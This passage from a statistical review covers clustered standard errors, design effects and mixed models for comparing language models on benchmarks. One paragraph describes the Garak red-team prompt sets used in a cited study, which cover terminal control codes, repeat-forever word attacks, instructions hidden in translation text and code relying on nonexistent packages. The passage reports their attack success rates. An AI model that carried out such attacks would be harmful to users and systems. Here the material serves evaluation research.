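| 6 and 7 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 5.4 points | ±0.9 | ±3.0 |

The top two models, calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b, are from the same series. Their scores differed on only 3% of the questions, and calme-3.2-78b's small lead was nearly the same in every subject. The models ranked fourth and fifth, calme-2.4-rys-78b and Reflection-70B, differed on 24% of the questions, and the lead varied between subjects by more than its average size. With 859 questions per subject, even an ICC of 0.036 has a large effect.

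Kotawala calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. This requires a gap of at least 2.8 standard errors, which is stricter than the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, and six were unresolved after the correction for subjects. The two that changed were the gaps between fourth and fifth place and between fifth and sixth. The first is still significant, at 2.6 standard errors, but the second, at 1.6, is not.

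With only 14 subjects, the ICCs are uncertain. Kotawala resampled the subjects 1,000 times and recalculated the number of unresolved gaps. The count was six in 55% of the resamples, five in 45%, and four in one resample. In a separate check that left out one subject at a time, the count was five when health, law or psychology was left out and six in the other 11 cases. The bootstrap kept each pair's overall gap fixed, although a different set of subjects would also change the gaps, so it measures only how stable the design effects are.

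Kotawala also tried other groupings. Random groups gave ICCs near zero and left four gaps unresolved, as expected. Splitting each subject into two halves left five unresolved, but this treats the halves as unrelated, which understates the clustering if a model's lead depends on the subject. Four groups based on difficulty left all nine gaps unresolved. This result seems the least informative, because Kotawala measured difficulty by the average accuracy of the same ten models. Grouping by difficulty also treats the difficulty levels as a random sample, although a new version of the test could easily keep the same mix.

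### Are 14 subjects a sample?

The same objection applies to the 14 subjects, which are strata like those of MMLU. If the claim is about which model is better on that mix of subjects, variation in the lead from subject to subject adds no uncertainty. The gap between the fourth and fifth models is then 6.6 ± 0.9 points, and four is the correct count of unresolved gaps.

The clustered intervals are for judging whether the lead would carry over to other academic fields, and they are rough even for that. The 14 subjects are not a random sample of fields, and with only 14 clusters the multiplier should be about 2.16 instead of 1.96. Kotawala calls the cluster analysis a sensitivity test, which seems right. Leaderboard ranks describe performance on the benchmark's own mix of subjects, so they don't need this correction. But when a lead varies across subjects as much as the fourth model's lead over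 the fifth, the overall gap is a poor guide for someone who cares about one subject, and the results by subject are more useful.

A subject treated as a stratum can still contain smaller clusters, such as several questions from one source. If the benchmark's builders sampled those sources, the comparison should cluster by source within each subject, much as De Silva and colleagues compared models rule by rule on DiagnosticIQ.

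### A bivariate probit simulation

The paired standard error, like the naive one, can fail on small benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by generating two models' answers to the same items from a bivariate probit, the two-outcome case of the multivariate probit.

They simulated each dataset as follows:

1. Draw accuracies θ_A and θ_B at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
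2. Draw a latent correlation r by taking a value from a beta distribution with a = 4 and b = 2, doubling it and subtracting 1. The average is 1/3, and about 19% of the values are negative.
3. For each item, draw two latent variables from a bivariate normal distribution with means Φ⁻¹(θ_A) and Φ⁻¹(θ_B), variances of 1 and correlation r.
4. Mark each model right if its latent variable is above zero.

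Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the latent mean that produces it, which lets the researcher set the two accuracies and the correlation separately.

The Bayesian method fits the same model by weighting random draws, as in the clustered simulation. Each draw of θ_A, θ_B and r gets a weight according to how probable it makes the observed counts of the four possible results on an item: both right, only A right, only B right and both wrong. With accuracies of 50% and r = 0.5, for example, the four probabilities are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the weight is

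(1/3)^(both right) × (1/6)^(only A right) × (1/6)^(only B right) × (1/3)^(both wrong)

The interval is the central 95% of the weighted values of θ_A − θ_B.

Bowyer and colleagues plotted coverage for the same dataset sizes as before, from 3 to 100 items. The Bayesian interval came close to the intended coverage at every size, while the bootstrap interval and the paired interval based on the normal distribution fell well short on small datasets. A simpler Bayesian method that ignores the pairing also did reasonably well, although its intervals were generally wider.

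As in the clustered simulation, the Bayesian method had an advantage because its assumptions matched how the data were generated. It still generally did at least as well as the paired normal interval when the accuracies were fixed or drawn from other distributions. The two methods had very similar coverage when the two models were equally accurate, and the Bayesian method was more reliable when the models' accuracies differed.

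This is probably partly because small samples often contain no item on which the two models' scores differ. If the scores differ on 10% of all items, a sample of ten will have no such item 35% of the time. The paired standard error is then zero, and the interval contains only zero. That interval contains the true difference if the models are equally good, but misses it otherwise.

These tests varied the accuracies but not the distribution of the correlation. That distribution suits unrelated models better than two versions of the same model. Kotawala's top two models had an observed correlation of 0.92, which at 50% accuracy corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.99. Only one or two of 10,000 draws would be that high, so the method would tend to give too wide an interval for such a pair.

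The simulation also treats items as independent. To cover grouped questions, it would need an extra shift for each AI model in each cluster, with a correlation between the two models' shifts. A high correlation would mean that the same clusters are hard for both models, which would keep the ICC of the differences low.

### Prompts that widen one comparison and sharpen another

The same clusters can make one comparison less certain and another more certain. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four AI models with web search to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in European cities. Each model answered each of 120 prompts five times, giving 20 answers per prompt and 2,400 in all. The outcome was whether an answer named an individual person.

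Answers to the same prompt had an ICC of 0.258. The design effect is therefore 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9, and the 2,400 answers are worth about 407 independent ones when estimating the overall rate. Comparisons between different prompts need a similar correction. For the nine English prompts that had exact translations into a local language, the models named someone in 37% of answers to the English versions and 16% of answers to the translations. A test that treated all 360 answers as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007, but the corrected p-value was 0.074. The models also named someone in 35% of answers about estate agents and 9% of answers about insurance brokers. This larger difference remained significant after the correction, with a p-value below 0.0000001.

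Comparisons between AI models work the other way, because every model answered every prompt. Some prompts make all four models more likely to name someone, and this shared effect cancels out of the difference. Experimenters call this blocking. If every pair of answers to a prompt has the same correlation ρ, then

variance of the difference between two models = (variance if all answers were independent) × (1 − ρ)

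GPT-5.6 Sol named someone in 21.8% of its answers and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3%, a gap of 12.5 points. Treating all the answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Blocking reduces it to 1.8 points, while wrongly applying the design effect of 5.9 would raise it to 5.0. With blocking, the gap is about 7.0 standard errors, close to the 6.85 that Żatuchin found with a test that compares the models within each prompt.

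This formula assumes that the gap between the models is the same on every prompt, apart from chance. That is unlikely here, since the models rarely named insurance brokers and so could not differ much on those prompts. For a claim about new prompts, the analyst should calculate the gap on each prompt and use the clustered paired standard error. If the true gap had a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, this would add 20/√120 = 1.8 points of uncertainty and raise the standard error from 1.8 to about 2.5 points. That is still only half the standard error obtained by applying the design effect for a single score.

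## Finding related questions when no labels exist

DROP records which passage each question belongs to, and MGSM records which problem each translation came from. Many benchmarks don't record these links, even when several questions were written from one template or source. An analyst can try to infer the clusters from the wording of the questions or from how a set of AI models performed on them. But similarly worded questions can differ in how hard they are for a model, and unrelated questions can have similar results because good models get both right.

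### Measuring similarity of wording

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, a paper from the Alan Turing Institute in the UK, used one to look for clusters in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. They calculated the Hopkins statistic, which compares two sets of distances:

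1. Pick some questions at random and measure how far each one is from its nearest neighbour. Call the total W.
2. Scatter the same number of random points evenly over the region that the questions occupy, and measure how far each point is from the nearest question. Call the total U.

Hopkins statistic = U/(U + W)

If the questions are spread evenly, the two totals are similar and the statistic is about 0.5. If the questions form tight groups, W is small and the statistic is closer to 1. The results ranged from 0.61 for copyright prompts in the safety benchmark HarmBench to 0.90 for MMLU's world history questions. GPQA scored 0.65 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scored 0.71. Llewellyn and colleagues take all 15 values as evidence of clusters.

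The lower values are weak evidence of groups, because embeddings can be far from evenly spread without forming any. For example, 1,000 points from a single normal distribution in 384 dimensions, the length of the embeddings used here, have a Hopkins statistic of about 0.61. This assumes that the random comparison points are spread evenly over the smallest box containing the data. A value of 0.90 is harder to explain this way. But even a high value doesn't show whether a model gets similar questions right together, because the calculation doesn't use any answers.

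### A model with inferred clusters

To connect wording with results, Llewellyn and colleagues used four sets of prompts from Garak, a program that tests language models for security weaknesses. One set asks for raw control codes that can disrupt a computer terminal. Another asks the model to repeat a word forever, which can make it output something else. A third hides instructions in a text to be translated, and the fourth requests JavaScript code that might rely on packages that don't exist. Each set has between 36 and 64 prompts. Two small models, Pythia and Mamba, each with 2.8 billion parameters, answered every set 25 times. A "success" means the attack worked, so a lower rate is better.

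For a set of n prompts, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a number of clusters from a prior distribution with a mean of about n/2.
2. Sort the prompts into that many clusters by merging the most similar ones.
3. Draw one success rate for each cluster from a beta distribution with a = 1 + successes and b = 1 + failures, counted over all the prompts in the cluster.
4. Average these rates, giving every cluster equal weight.
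5. Weight the result by how probable the observed successes and failures are with this number of clusters.

After 10,000 repetitions, the weighted average is the corrected success rate and the spread of the weighted values gives its interval.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method by hiding a fifth of the prompts at a time and predicting their results. The average error was 4–73% lower than without clusters. Mamba had both the largest improvement, on the control-code prompts, and the smallest, on the translation prompts. Hand-labelled clusters and clusters based on simple word counts gave similar errors, which suggests that the method found real groups.

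This is good evidence that similar prompts in these four sets help predict one another. But the researchers used the human labels to spread each cluster across the five parts, so the visible prompts usually included some closely related to the hidden one. The test therefore does not show how well the method predicts new kinds of attack. It also does not measure how often the method's intervals contain the true success rate.

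Llewellyn and colleagues also conclude that the usual methods overcount independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. This factor is the number of prompts divided by the inferred number of clusters, and the prior alone puts it near 2. With 64 prompts, about 95% of the prior draws have between 22 and 44 clusters, or factors of 1.5 to 2.9. They report that the results changed little under other broad priors, but strongly informative priors affected them.

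A larger problem is that dividing the number of prompts by the number of clusters treats each cluster as a single observation, which is correct only if the ICC is 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead applies the design effect to attack prompts built from templates. With ten prompts per template and an ICC of 0.1, the number of prompts overstates the effective sample size by a factor of 1.9. Dividing by the number of templates would give a factor of 10.

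### Does similar wording mean similar results?

Evidence from other benchmarks is less encouraging. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested whether prompts with similar embeddings also had similar results across models. They used four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 language models on each, and found a significant relationship only on CNN/Daily Mail, where models summarise news articles and receive a continuous score instead of a right or wrong mark.

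Another benchmark, ANLI, tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. It includes human explanations of why an earlier model got each prompt wrong. These explanations predicted which prompts had similar results, while the wording of the prompts did not. Some people wrote, for example, that the model could not do arithmetic. A question about election results and one about football scores can both require addition, but an embedding may place them far apart.

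In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to remove similar prompts from four benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. At the higher settings of their similarity threshold, this removed an average of 25–48% of the prompts. Across all settings, the new ranking of 66 models had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original ranking in 84% of cases.

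This helps save money, but it doesn't show that the removed prompts were redundant. Removing half of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions at random would raise the naive standard error of a model with 50% accuracy only from 0.46 to 0.64 points. Random removal would also preserve most of the ranking, because the 66 models differ widely in ability.

### One success rate per cluster

The Turing Institute method also assumes that all prompts in a cluster have exactly the same success rate, so the number of clusters it infers depends on how often the evaluator runs each prompt. Suppose two similar prompts succeed in 40% and 60% of runs. With 25 runs each, the results favour a single shared rate by a factor of 1.1, but with 250 runs each, they favour separate rates by a factor of about 2,500. With more runs, the method would therefore tend to find more clusters and report a larger effective sample size,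 even though the prompts are the same.

Llewellyn and colleagues suggest letting success rates vary within clusters. That would make the method more like an ordinary mixed model, in which related prompts are only partly alike.

### Equal weights change the score

The method gives each cluster the same weight, whether it contains one prompt or twenty. If eight similar prompts each succeed 90% of the time and two unrelated ones each succeed 30% of the time, the average success rate is 78% over prompts and 50% over the three clusters. Both averages are valid, but they measure different things.

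This choice affects which model looks safer on the control-code prompts. The table gives the estimated attack success rate, with the interval in brackets.

| Method | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt counts equally | 31% (22–40%) | 21% (13–28%) |
| Clusters from embeddings | 26% (24–28%) | 24% (24–24%) |
| Clusters from word counts | 25% (25–26%) | 24% (24–25%) |
| Clusters labelled by people | 20% (20–20%) | 23% (23–24%) |

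Mamba appears 10 points more vulnerable than Pythia when every prompt counts equally, but 3 points less vulnerable when every human-labeled cluster counts equally. Equal cluster weights make sense if the repeated prompts are accidental, for example because someone wrote many variations of one attack. They make less sense if the number of prompts reflects how common each kind of request is. A clustered standard error avoids this choice because it changes only the error bar, not the score.

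The corrected intervals were narrower than the naive ones for both models on all four sets, which is surprising because allowing for positively correlated prompts should make generalised accuracy less certain.

This seems to be because the method averages over the clusters in the test set as if they were the only ones of interest. Its interval reflects uncertainty about their number and success rates, but not about which clusters another test set would contain. Suppose a test set has 16 clusters whose success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points. The average would vary by about 30/√16 = 7.5 points from one draw of 16 clusters to another, and running the original prompts more often would not reduce this variation. The corrected interval therefore suits a reweighted version of benchmark accuracy. For generalised accuracy, the analyst needs a model that treats the clusters as a sample,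 such as the beta-binomial model of Bowyer and colleagues.

### Looking for similar results across models

Ailem and colleagues looked for related prompts by comparing results rather than text. They listed each prompt's scores, one for each AI model, and measured how similar the lists were for every pair of prompts. They then randomly shuffled each model's scores across the prompts and measured the similarities again. Shuffling preserves each model's accuracy but breaks any connection between prompts. If the real lists are more alike than nearly all the shuffled ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that the results are random.

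The test rejected the null hypothesis on all four benchmarks for at least some measures of similarity. On the three benchmarks with right/wrong answers, comparing the whole distribution of similarities gave p-values of 0.00002. Comparing the average share of models with matching scores gave p-values of 0.52 to 0.60, but this version could not have detected any relationship between prompts, because the share of prompt pairs on which a model's scores match depends only on the model's accuracy, which shuffling does not change.

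Shuffling also removes differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose every model answers each question independently, with a 90% chance of being correct on easy questions and a 10% chance on hard ones, and half the questions are of each kind. A model's scores on two questions match 82% of the time if the questions are equally difficult and 18% of the time if one is easy and the other hard. After shuffling, they match 50% of the time for every pair. The test would therefore reject its null hypothesis even though no questions share a passage, template or source.

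A better test would preserve each question's difficulty as well as each model's accuracy. The computer can find two models and two questions where one model got only the first question right and the other got only the second right, then swap the two models' results on those questions. This doesn't change any model's score or the number of right answers to any question. Under the Rasch model, all tables with the same totals are equally likely, so extra similarity in the real table would be evidence of something beyond ability and difficulty.

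Ailem and colleagues also drew 100,000 sets of random prompt weights to test how much scores depend on the weighting. Scores changed by up to 10% on the three right/wrong benchmarks and up to 3% on the summaries. On ANLI, the top two models swapped places in about half the draws.

These shifts can also occur without clusters. With 1,200 independent questions and 50% accuracy, random weights of this kind give scores a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the same as the naive standard error. The highest and lowest of 100,000 such scores would be about 12 points apart.

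For other weightings, Ailem and colleagues grouped prompts by the models' results and then, for example, kept only one prompt from each group. These weightings changed a model's rank by up to five places in comparisons of up to 14 models, which shows that rankings can depend on the mix of prompts. But the groups came from the same results that determined the ranking, so they are not evidence of a shared source. Grouping by results would also be a poor basis for a clustered standard error. In an extreme case, an analyst who put all of a model's right answers in some groups and all its wrong answers in others would find an ICC of 1 even if the answers were independent.

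### Why unrelated questions correlate across models

Even if all questions are equally hard, results on different questions correlate across models because some models are better than others. The arithmetic is the same as for easy and hard passages. If half of all models have 90% accuracy and the other half have 40%, results on two unrelated questions have a correlation of 0.27 across models, even though each model's answers are independent.

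This number should not go into the design effect for one model's score, because differences in ability between models do not make that score less certain. It only shows that the benchmark distinguishes good models from weak ones.

The same explanation accounts for the earlier result from Truong and colleagues that a single ability never produces negative tetrachoric correlations. They assume that a model's total score contains all the information its answers give about its ability, which implies the Rasch model. Under the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer rises with ability on every question, so the covariance between two questions across models cannot be negative. We should therefore expect positive correlations between unrelated questions.

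Negative correlations are more informative. They can occur when questions require different skills, especially if models that are good at one skill tend to be bad at the other. They can also reveal flawed questions. Truong and colleagues used tetrachoric correlations to flag the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks, and experts found flaws in up to 84% of them. Some had a wrong answer key, which tends to penalise strong models.

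### Checking what ability and difficulty leave unexplained

Before looking for clusters, the analyst has to remove the effects of ability and difficulty. The standard check in educational testing is Yen's Q3. The analyst fits an item response model and subtracts the predicted chance of a right answer from each score. The remainder is positive if an AI model did better on a question than predicted and negative if it did worse. Q3 is the correlation between the remainders for two questions across all the AI models.

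If the questions are otherwise independent, Q3 averages slightly below zero, at about −1/(n − 1) for n questions, according to a passage from Yen quoted in *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*. The average is negative because the fitted ability depends on the same scores, so doing better than predicted on some questions means doing worse than predicted on others. A common rule is to flag pairs whose Q3 is more than 0.20 above the average. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* takes this rule from Christensen and colleagues.

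Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this check to five benchmarks in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, using between 3,467 and 4,680 language models for each. Their item response model also accounts for weak language models answering some questions correctly by guessing or for other unintended reasons.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average Q3 | Pairs over 0.20 above average | Pairs over 0.30 above average |
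|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the independence assumption holds reasonably well, apart from a few pairs that probably share a template or topic. That may be enough for estimating ability from fewer questions, which is their purpose, but a small share of related pairs can matter for an error bar. Each TruthfulQA question can pair with 626 others, so if 2.1% of pairs are related, each question has 13 related questions on average. If their correlations were all 0.20 and the rest were zero, the design effect would be 1 + 13 × 0.20 = 3.6.

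Some flagged pairs may still be correlated only by chance. Chance correlations as large as 0.20 would be extremely rare across thousands of independent models, but many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *AI Cartography*). In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) removed models with very similar answers and still warn that the remaining 114 provide less information than 114 independent ones would.

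If Li and colleagues' models carried only as much information as about 135 independent ones, chance alone would put about 1% of question pairs above a correlation of 0.20, which is about the share found on HellaSwag and ARC. But chance would put only about 0.02% above 0.30, and the measured share was 0.2%, so at least some of the dependence is probably real.

Hardy and colleagues found stronger signs of dependence in results from more than 4,000 AI models on six benchmarks. They repeatedly drew small sets of questions and compared six explanations for the correlations, ranging from a single general ability to a general ability plus a separate skill for each benchmark. They then tested whether allowing extra correlation between two questions would improve the fit. Under all six explanations, some pairs were more strongly related than predicted. The more flexible explanations still fitted well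 after they randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, so a question's benchmark accounted for only part of the correlations.

These leftover correlations can arise even between dissimilar questions. Hardy and colleagues show mathematically that any trait missing from the statistical model can produce them. Suppose some AI models often ignore instructions about answer format. They will do worse than expected on every question with a strict format, whether it concerns algebra or history, so those questions will have a positive Q3 even though they have no common source. A repeated error in the answer key could have the same effect. Land and Bikel found that mistakes from older datasets such as GSM8K had been copied into newer benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same question.

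Combining Q3 with the text of the questions can help tell these explanations apart. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for the criteria that a grader uses to judge an answer. For each pair of criteria, it estimates the answer's quality from the other criteria only, so the pair being tested cannot influence the estimate. It compares the resulting Q3 with values from simulated data that contain no extra dependence, because errors in the estimated quality create some correlation on their own. It then checks whether redundant pairs are more common among criteria with similar wording. The same approach could be used on benchmark questions. A high Q3 for questions with similar text would suggest a common template or source, while a high Q3 for questions with unrelated text would point towards a missing trait or a grading problem.

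### What a low Q3 can miss

Q3 cannot detect clusters that are hard or easy for every model, because the estimated item difficulties already account for any difficulty that all models share. If every model got 80% of the questions right on easy passages and 40% on hard ones, Q3 would be about zero, even though each model's ICC would be 0.17.

In the mixed model's notation, Q3 reflects the model-specific cluster effects w_jc but not the shared cluster difficulty u_c. A low Q3 is therefore more reassuring when comparing two models, because shared difficulty largely cancels, than when estimating the error bar on one model's generalised accuracy.

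To find shared difficulty, the analyst can check whether similarly worded questions also have similar estimated difficulties. This check requires results from several models, but it works even if Q3 is not above zero. With only one model's answers, the analyst can group the questions by their text and calculate the clustered standard error. The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the answers, because trying many groupings and keeping the one with the largest effect would exaggerate the clustering.

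If the clustered standard error is much larger than the naive one, and there are enough groups to estimate it well, the naive error bar is probably too narrow for generalised accuracy. If the two are similar, the questions may still be related, because the embedding may have separated questions that share a source. When Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro questions at random, the ICCs were near zero even though some models' leads varied widely between subjects. Benchmark builders can spare users this guesswork by publishing the template, document or repository behind each question.

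## Mixed models fitted to real evaluation results

Several research groups have fitted mixed models to language-model evaluation results. A mixed model corrects for shared passages or sources only if it has a random effect for them. Two prominent applications, from government institutes in the US and the UK, mainly model differences between questions and between benchmarks, so we can learn little from them about clusters within a benchmark. A few smaller studies include a random effect for a shared source.

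### Question difficulty in the NIST evaluation

Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). NIST's *New Report*, a web summary from February 2026, compares three ways of estimating generalised accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The first is a simple average, which treats the results as independent. The second averages several runs of each question, which removes some of the randomness in the answers. The third is a GLMM with a random effect for each question's difficulty. All three gave similar estimates, but the simple average had the widest intervals and the GLMM had the narrowest.

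The GLMM can use more information because all 22 AI models answered the same questions. If most of them fail a question, it is probably hard, and the combined results show how widely difficulty varies. The GLMM also assumes that difficulties follow a particular distribution, usually a normal one. It calculates average accuracy from the centre and spread of that distribution, so the estimate depends less on how many very hard questions the benchmark happens to contain.

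The gain from this can be small. Suppose a probit model has 90% accuracy on 198 questions, half of its latent variance is between questions, and there are enough runs to remove the randomness in the answers. Plain averaging gives a 95% interval of ±2.1 points. If the analyst knew the spread of difficulties exactly, the interval would shrink to ±1.7. But the other AI models answered the same 198 questions, so the analyst can't learn from them how varied a different set would be. Accounting for the uncertainty in the estimated spread widens the interval to almost ±2.1 again. A much narrower interval would need stronger assumptions or information from elsewhere.

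NIST limits its claim of greater efficiency to well-specified GLMMs. Question difficulties have to roughly follow the assumed distribution, and the interval has to include the uncertainty in their spread. The same questions also have to be hard for all the AI models, unless the GLMM has an effect for each pairing of AI model and question. If the hard questions differ between AI models and the GLMM lacks this effect, it treats an AI model's repeated failures on one question as independent.

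Suppose an AI model answers 198 questions eight times each. The variance of its success rates across questions is 0.10, of which 0.06 is difficulty shared by all AI models and 0.04 is specific to this one. Randomness adds a variance of 0.08 to each answer. The correct standard error is √[(0.10 + 0.08/8)/198], or 2.4 points. Without the model-specific effect, an analysis would treat the 0.04 as part of this randomness and divide it by eight too, giving 1.9 points.

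### Why a question effect is not a cluster effect

A random effect for each question correlates repeated answers to that question, but it does not correlate answers to different questions, because the GLMM draws each question's difficulty independently. If ten questions share a hard passage, the GLMM treats them as ten separate hard questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 passages with ten questions each, and the AI model answers each question many times. Its success rates have a variance of 0.08 across questions, of which 0.03 lies between passages. A GLMM with only question effects would treat all 0.08 as independent variation and give a standard error of about √(0.08/200), or 2.0 points. The correct figure is √(0.03/20 + 0.05/200), or 4.2 points. Testing more AI models on the same questions would not correct this underestimate.

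The question effect still helps separate variation between questions from variation within them. A set of the tested AI models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". In the first, models solve word problems about small tables of data, and in the second, they judge whether arguments are logically valid. NIST reports that the models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but that their success varied more from one table question to another.

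This affects whether an evaluator should spend a budget on more runs or more questions. Suppose each task has 250 questions and a total variance of 0.14. For the tables, 0.10 of that is between questions and 0.04 is within them, and for the fallacies the split is reversed. With one run per question, both scores have a standard error of 2.4 points as estimates of generalised accuracy. Ten runs per question would reduce it to 1.4 points for the fallacies but only to 2.0 for the tables, so the tables need more questions. The new questions would help less if many of them used the same table, because they would form a cluster.

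The estimated difficulties can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the AI models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the models' results. NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

### HiBayES and its nested models

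Luettgau and colleagues developed HiBayES at the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. It fits Bayesian models to data in which repeated answers are nested in questions, questions in benchmarks, and benchmarks in broader domains such as coding. Each benchmark has its own success rate, but the rates within a domain are modelled as coming from a common distribution. This moves each estimate slightly towards the others, an effect called partial pooling.

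The first dataset contains the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to two coding benchmarks, MBPP and DS-1000, and two reasoning benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H. The second contains the results of four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents.

The first example estimates Claude's accuracy in each domain, using one answer per question. Luettgau and colleagues compare the resulting 95% intervals with bars of one standard error, which they call much narrower and warn could lead to overconfident conclusions. But any 95% interval is about twice as wide as a bar of one standard error, so the table adds the naive 95% interval for a fairer comparison.

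| Domain | Answers | HiBayES estimate | HiBayES 95% interval | One naive standard error either side | Naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 6,768 | 84% | 83–85% | 83.6–84.4% | 83.1–84.9% |
| Coding | 1,257 | 47% | 44–49% | 45.6–48.4% | 44.2–49.8% |

The HiBayES intervals are almost the same as the naive ones. The model used in this example cannot correct for clustering, because it gives every question in a domain the same success rate and treats the answers as independent. RACE-H has several questions per passage, but the model has no passage effect. Miller's clustered standard error for RACE-H was 1.10 times the naive one. If the same ratio held for RACE-H here, the reasoning interval would be about 5% wider.

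The choice of benchmarks matters far more. In the second example, Claude's accuracy on DS-1000 is about 37%, which implies about 86% on MBPP. The 47% for coding is low mainly because DS-1000 supplied 1,000 of the 1,257 questions. If the two benchmarks counted equally, the figure would be about 61%. The narrow interval applies to this mix of questions and is a poor guide to how Claude would do on another coding benchmark.

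The same issue affects the overall score. Luettgau and colleagues think that averaging all the answers overstates Claude's performance, because most of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall estimate midway between the two domains, so it estimates performance in the average domain rather than accuracy on the average question. The equal cluster weights in the Turing Institute's method also change what is being estimated.

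The second example compares Claude with GPT-4o and adds a level for benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000 (an interval of 47–53%, against 34–40% for Claude) and on BoolQ (80–83% against 75–78%). These intervals are again close to the naive ones. The mixed model has no effect for individual questions, so it doesn't take into account that both AI models answered the same ones. A paired comparison would probably have been more precise.

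### Repeated attempts by AI agents

The GAIA example does account for one kind of cluster, repeated attempts at the same task. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini attempted the tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview used one setting. The plan was ten attempts at each task, and the dataset has 11,650 attempts in total. On most tasks, the AI models either always succeeded or always failed, so repeated attempts at a task were strongly correlated.

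Luettgau and colleagues compared three models of these results:

- A binomial model has effects for the AI model, the difficulty level, the task and the level of reasoning effort.
- A beta-binomial model has the same effects but also lets the success rate vary for each combination of AI model, task and effort.
- A null model is binomial and leaves out reasoning effort.

They ranked the three statistical models by WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data, and the beta-binomial model came first. This suggests that attempts by the same AI model at the same task are more alike than the task's difficulty explains. A GLMM with only question effects leaves out this pairing effect.

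Luettgau and colleagues also take the ranking as evidence that reasoning effort matters. But the winning model adds both reasoning effort and extra variation to the null model. A beta-binomial model without reasoning effort would have been a fairer comparison. The winning model's estimated effects are more direct evidence. Greater effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels and o1 on easy and medium tasks, but had no clear effect for o1 on hard tasks.

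### Random effects for a shared source

Chen and colleagues fitted mixed models to questions about teaching, diet and caregiving, with a random effect for the recommended practice behind each group of questions. In the caregiving data, the baseline is DeepSeek-V3's performance on one type of question. Its estimated log-odds of a correct answer are 1.97, with a standard error of 0.229, which corresponds to 88% accuracy on a typical practice and a 95% interval from 82% to 92%. The interval is wide partly because the 52 practices differ widely in difficulty.

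The standard errors for differences between AI models are much smaller, at about 0.075. The smaller errors are partly justified, because shared difficulty cancels out of a comparison. But the GLMM assumes that the difference between two AI models in log-odds is the same for every practice. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing the observed and predicted number of right answers for each pairing of AI model and practice. In teaching, 38 of 288 pairings had standardised residuals larger than three in absolute value, compared with about one expected by chance.

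The AI models therefore seem to differ in which teaching practices they find hard. An effect for each pairing of AI model and practice would represent this and probably widen the intervals for differences between AI models. With 67 questions per practice, even an ICC of 0.02 in those differences would make the correct standard error about 1.5 times as large.

In *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) used a random effect for each of 200 research papers. Eight AI models answered the same yes/no questions about every paper, such as whether it used language models or reported its computing costs. They wanted to find a cheap AI model that could match an expensive one at reviewing 5,285 papers.

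The outcome in this GLMM is whether the AI model answered "yes", not whether it was correct. Two AI models can answer "yes" equally often but about different papers, so similar "yes" rates do not show similar accuracy. McGinness and colleagues also report agreement rates between the AI models, and the five strongest agreed on more than 90% of answers.

The GLMM has an effect for each paper but none for each question about a paper, so it misses some of the correlation between two AI models' answers to the same question. If two AI models each answer "yes" to 25% of the questions and disagree on 10%, the paired standard error of the difference in their rates is about half the unpaired one. The paper effect already captures some of this agreement, so adding question effects would probably reduce the standard error by less than that.

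The missing effect could change a conclusion. McGinness and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.80 times the odds of answering "yes" as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.32). If the standard error were about a third smaller, the difference would be significant. The missing effect would make the error bar too wide, so the two models would look more alike than they are.

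### What fitted models add

Unlike a clustered standard error, a mixed model can show how much of a score's variance comes from each source, which helps an evaluator plan the next test. On MMLU, Messing attributed 72.2% of the variance of the estimated score to differences between questions within a subject category, 7.7% to differences between categories, and 10.5% to particular AI models doing unusually well or badly on particular questions. These figures come from a linear mixed model, but a log-odds version gave a similar share for differences between questions.

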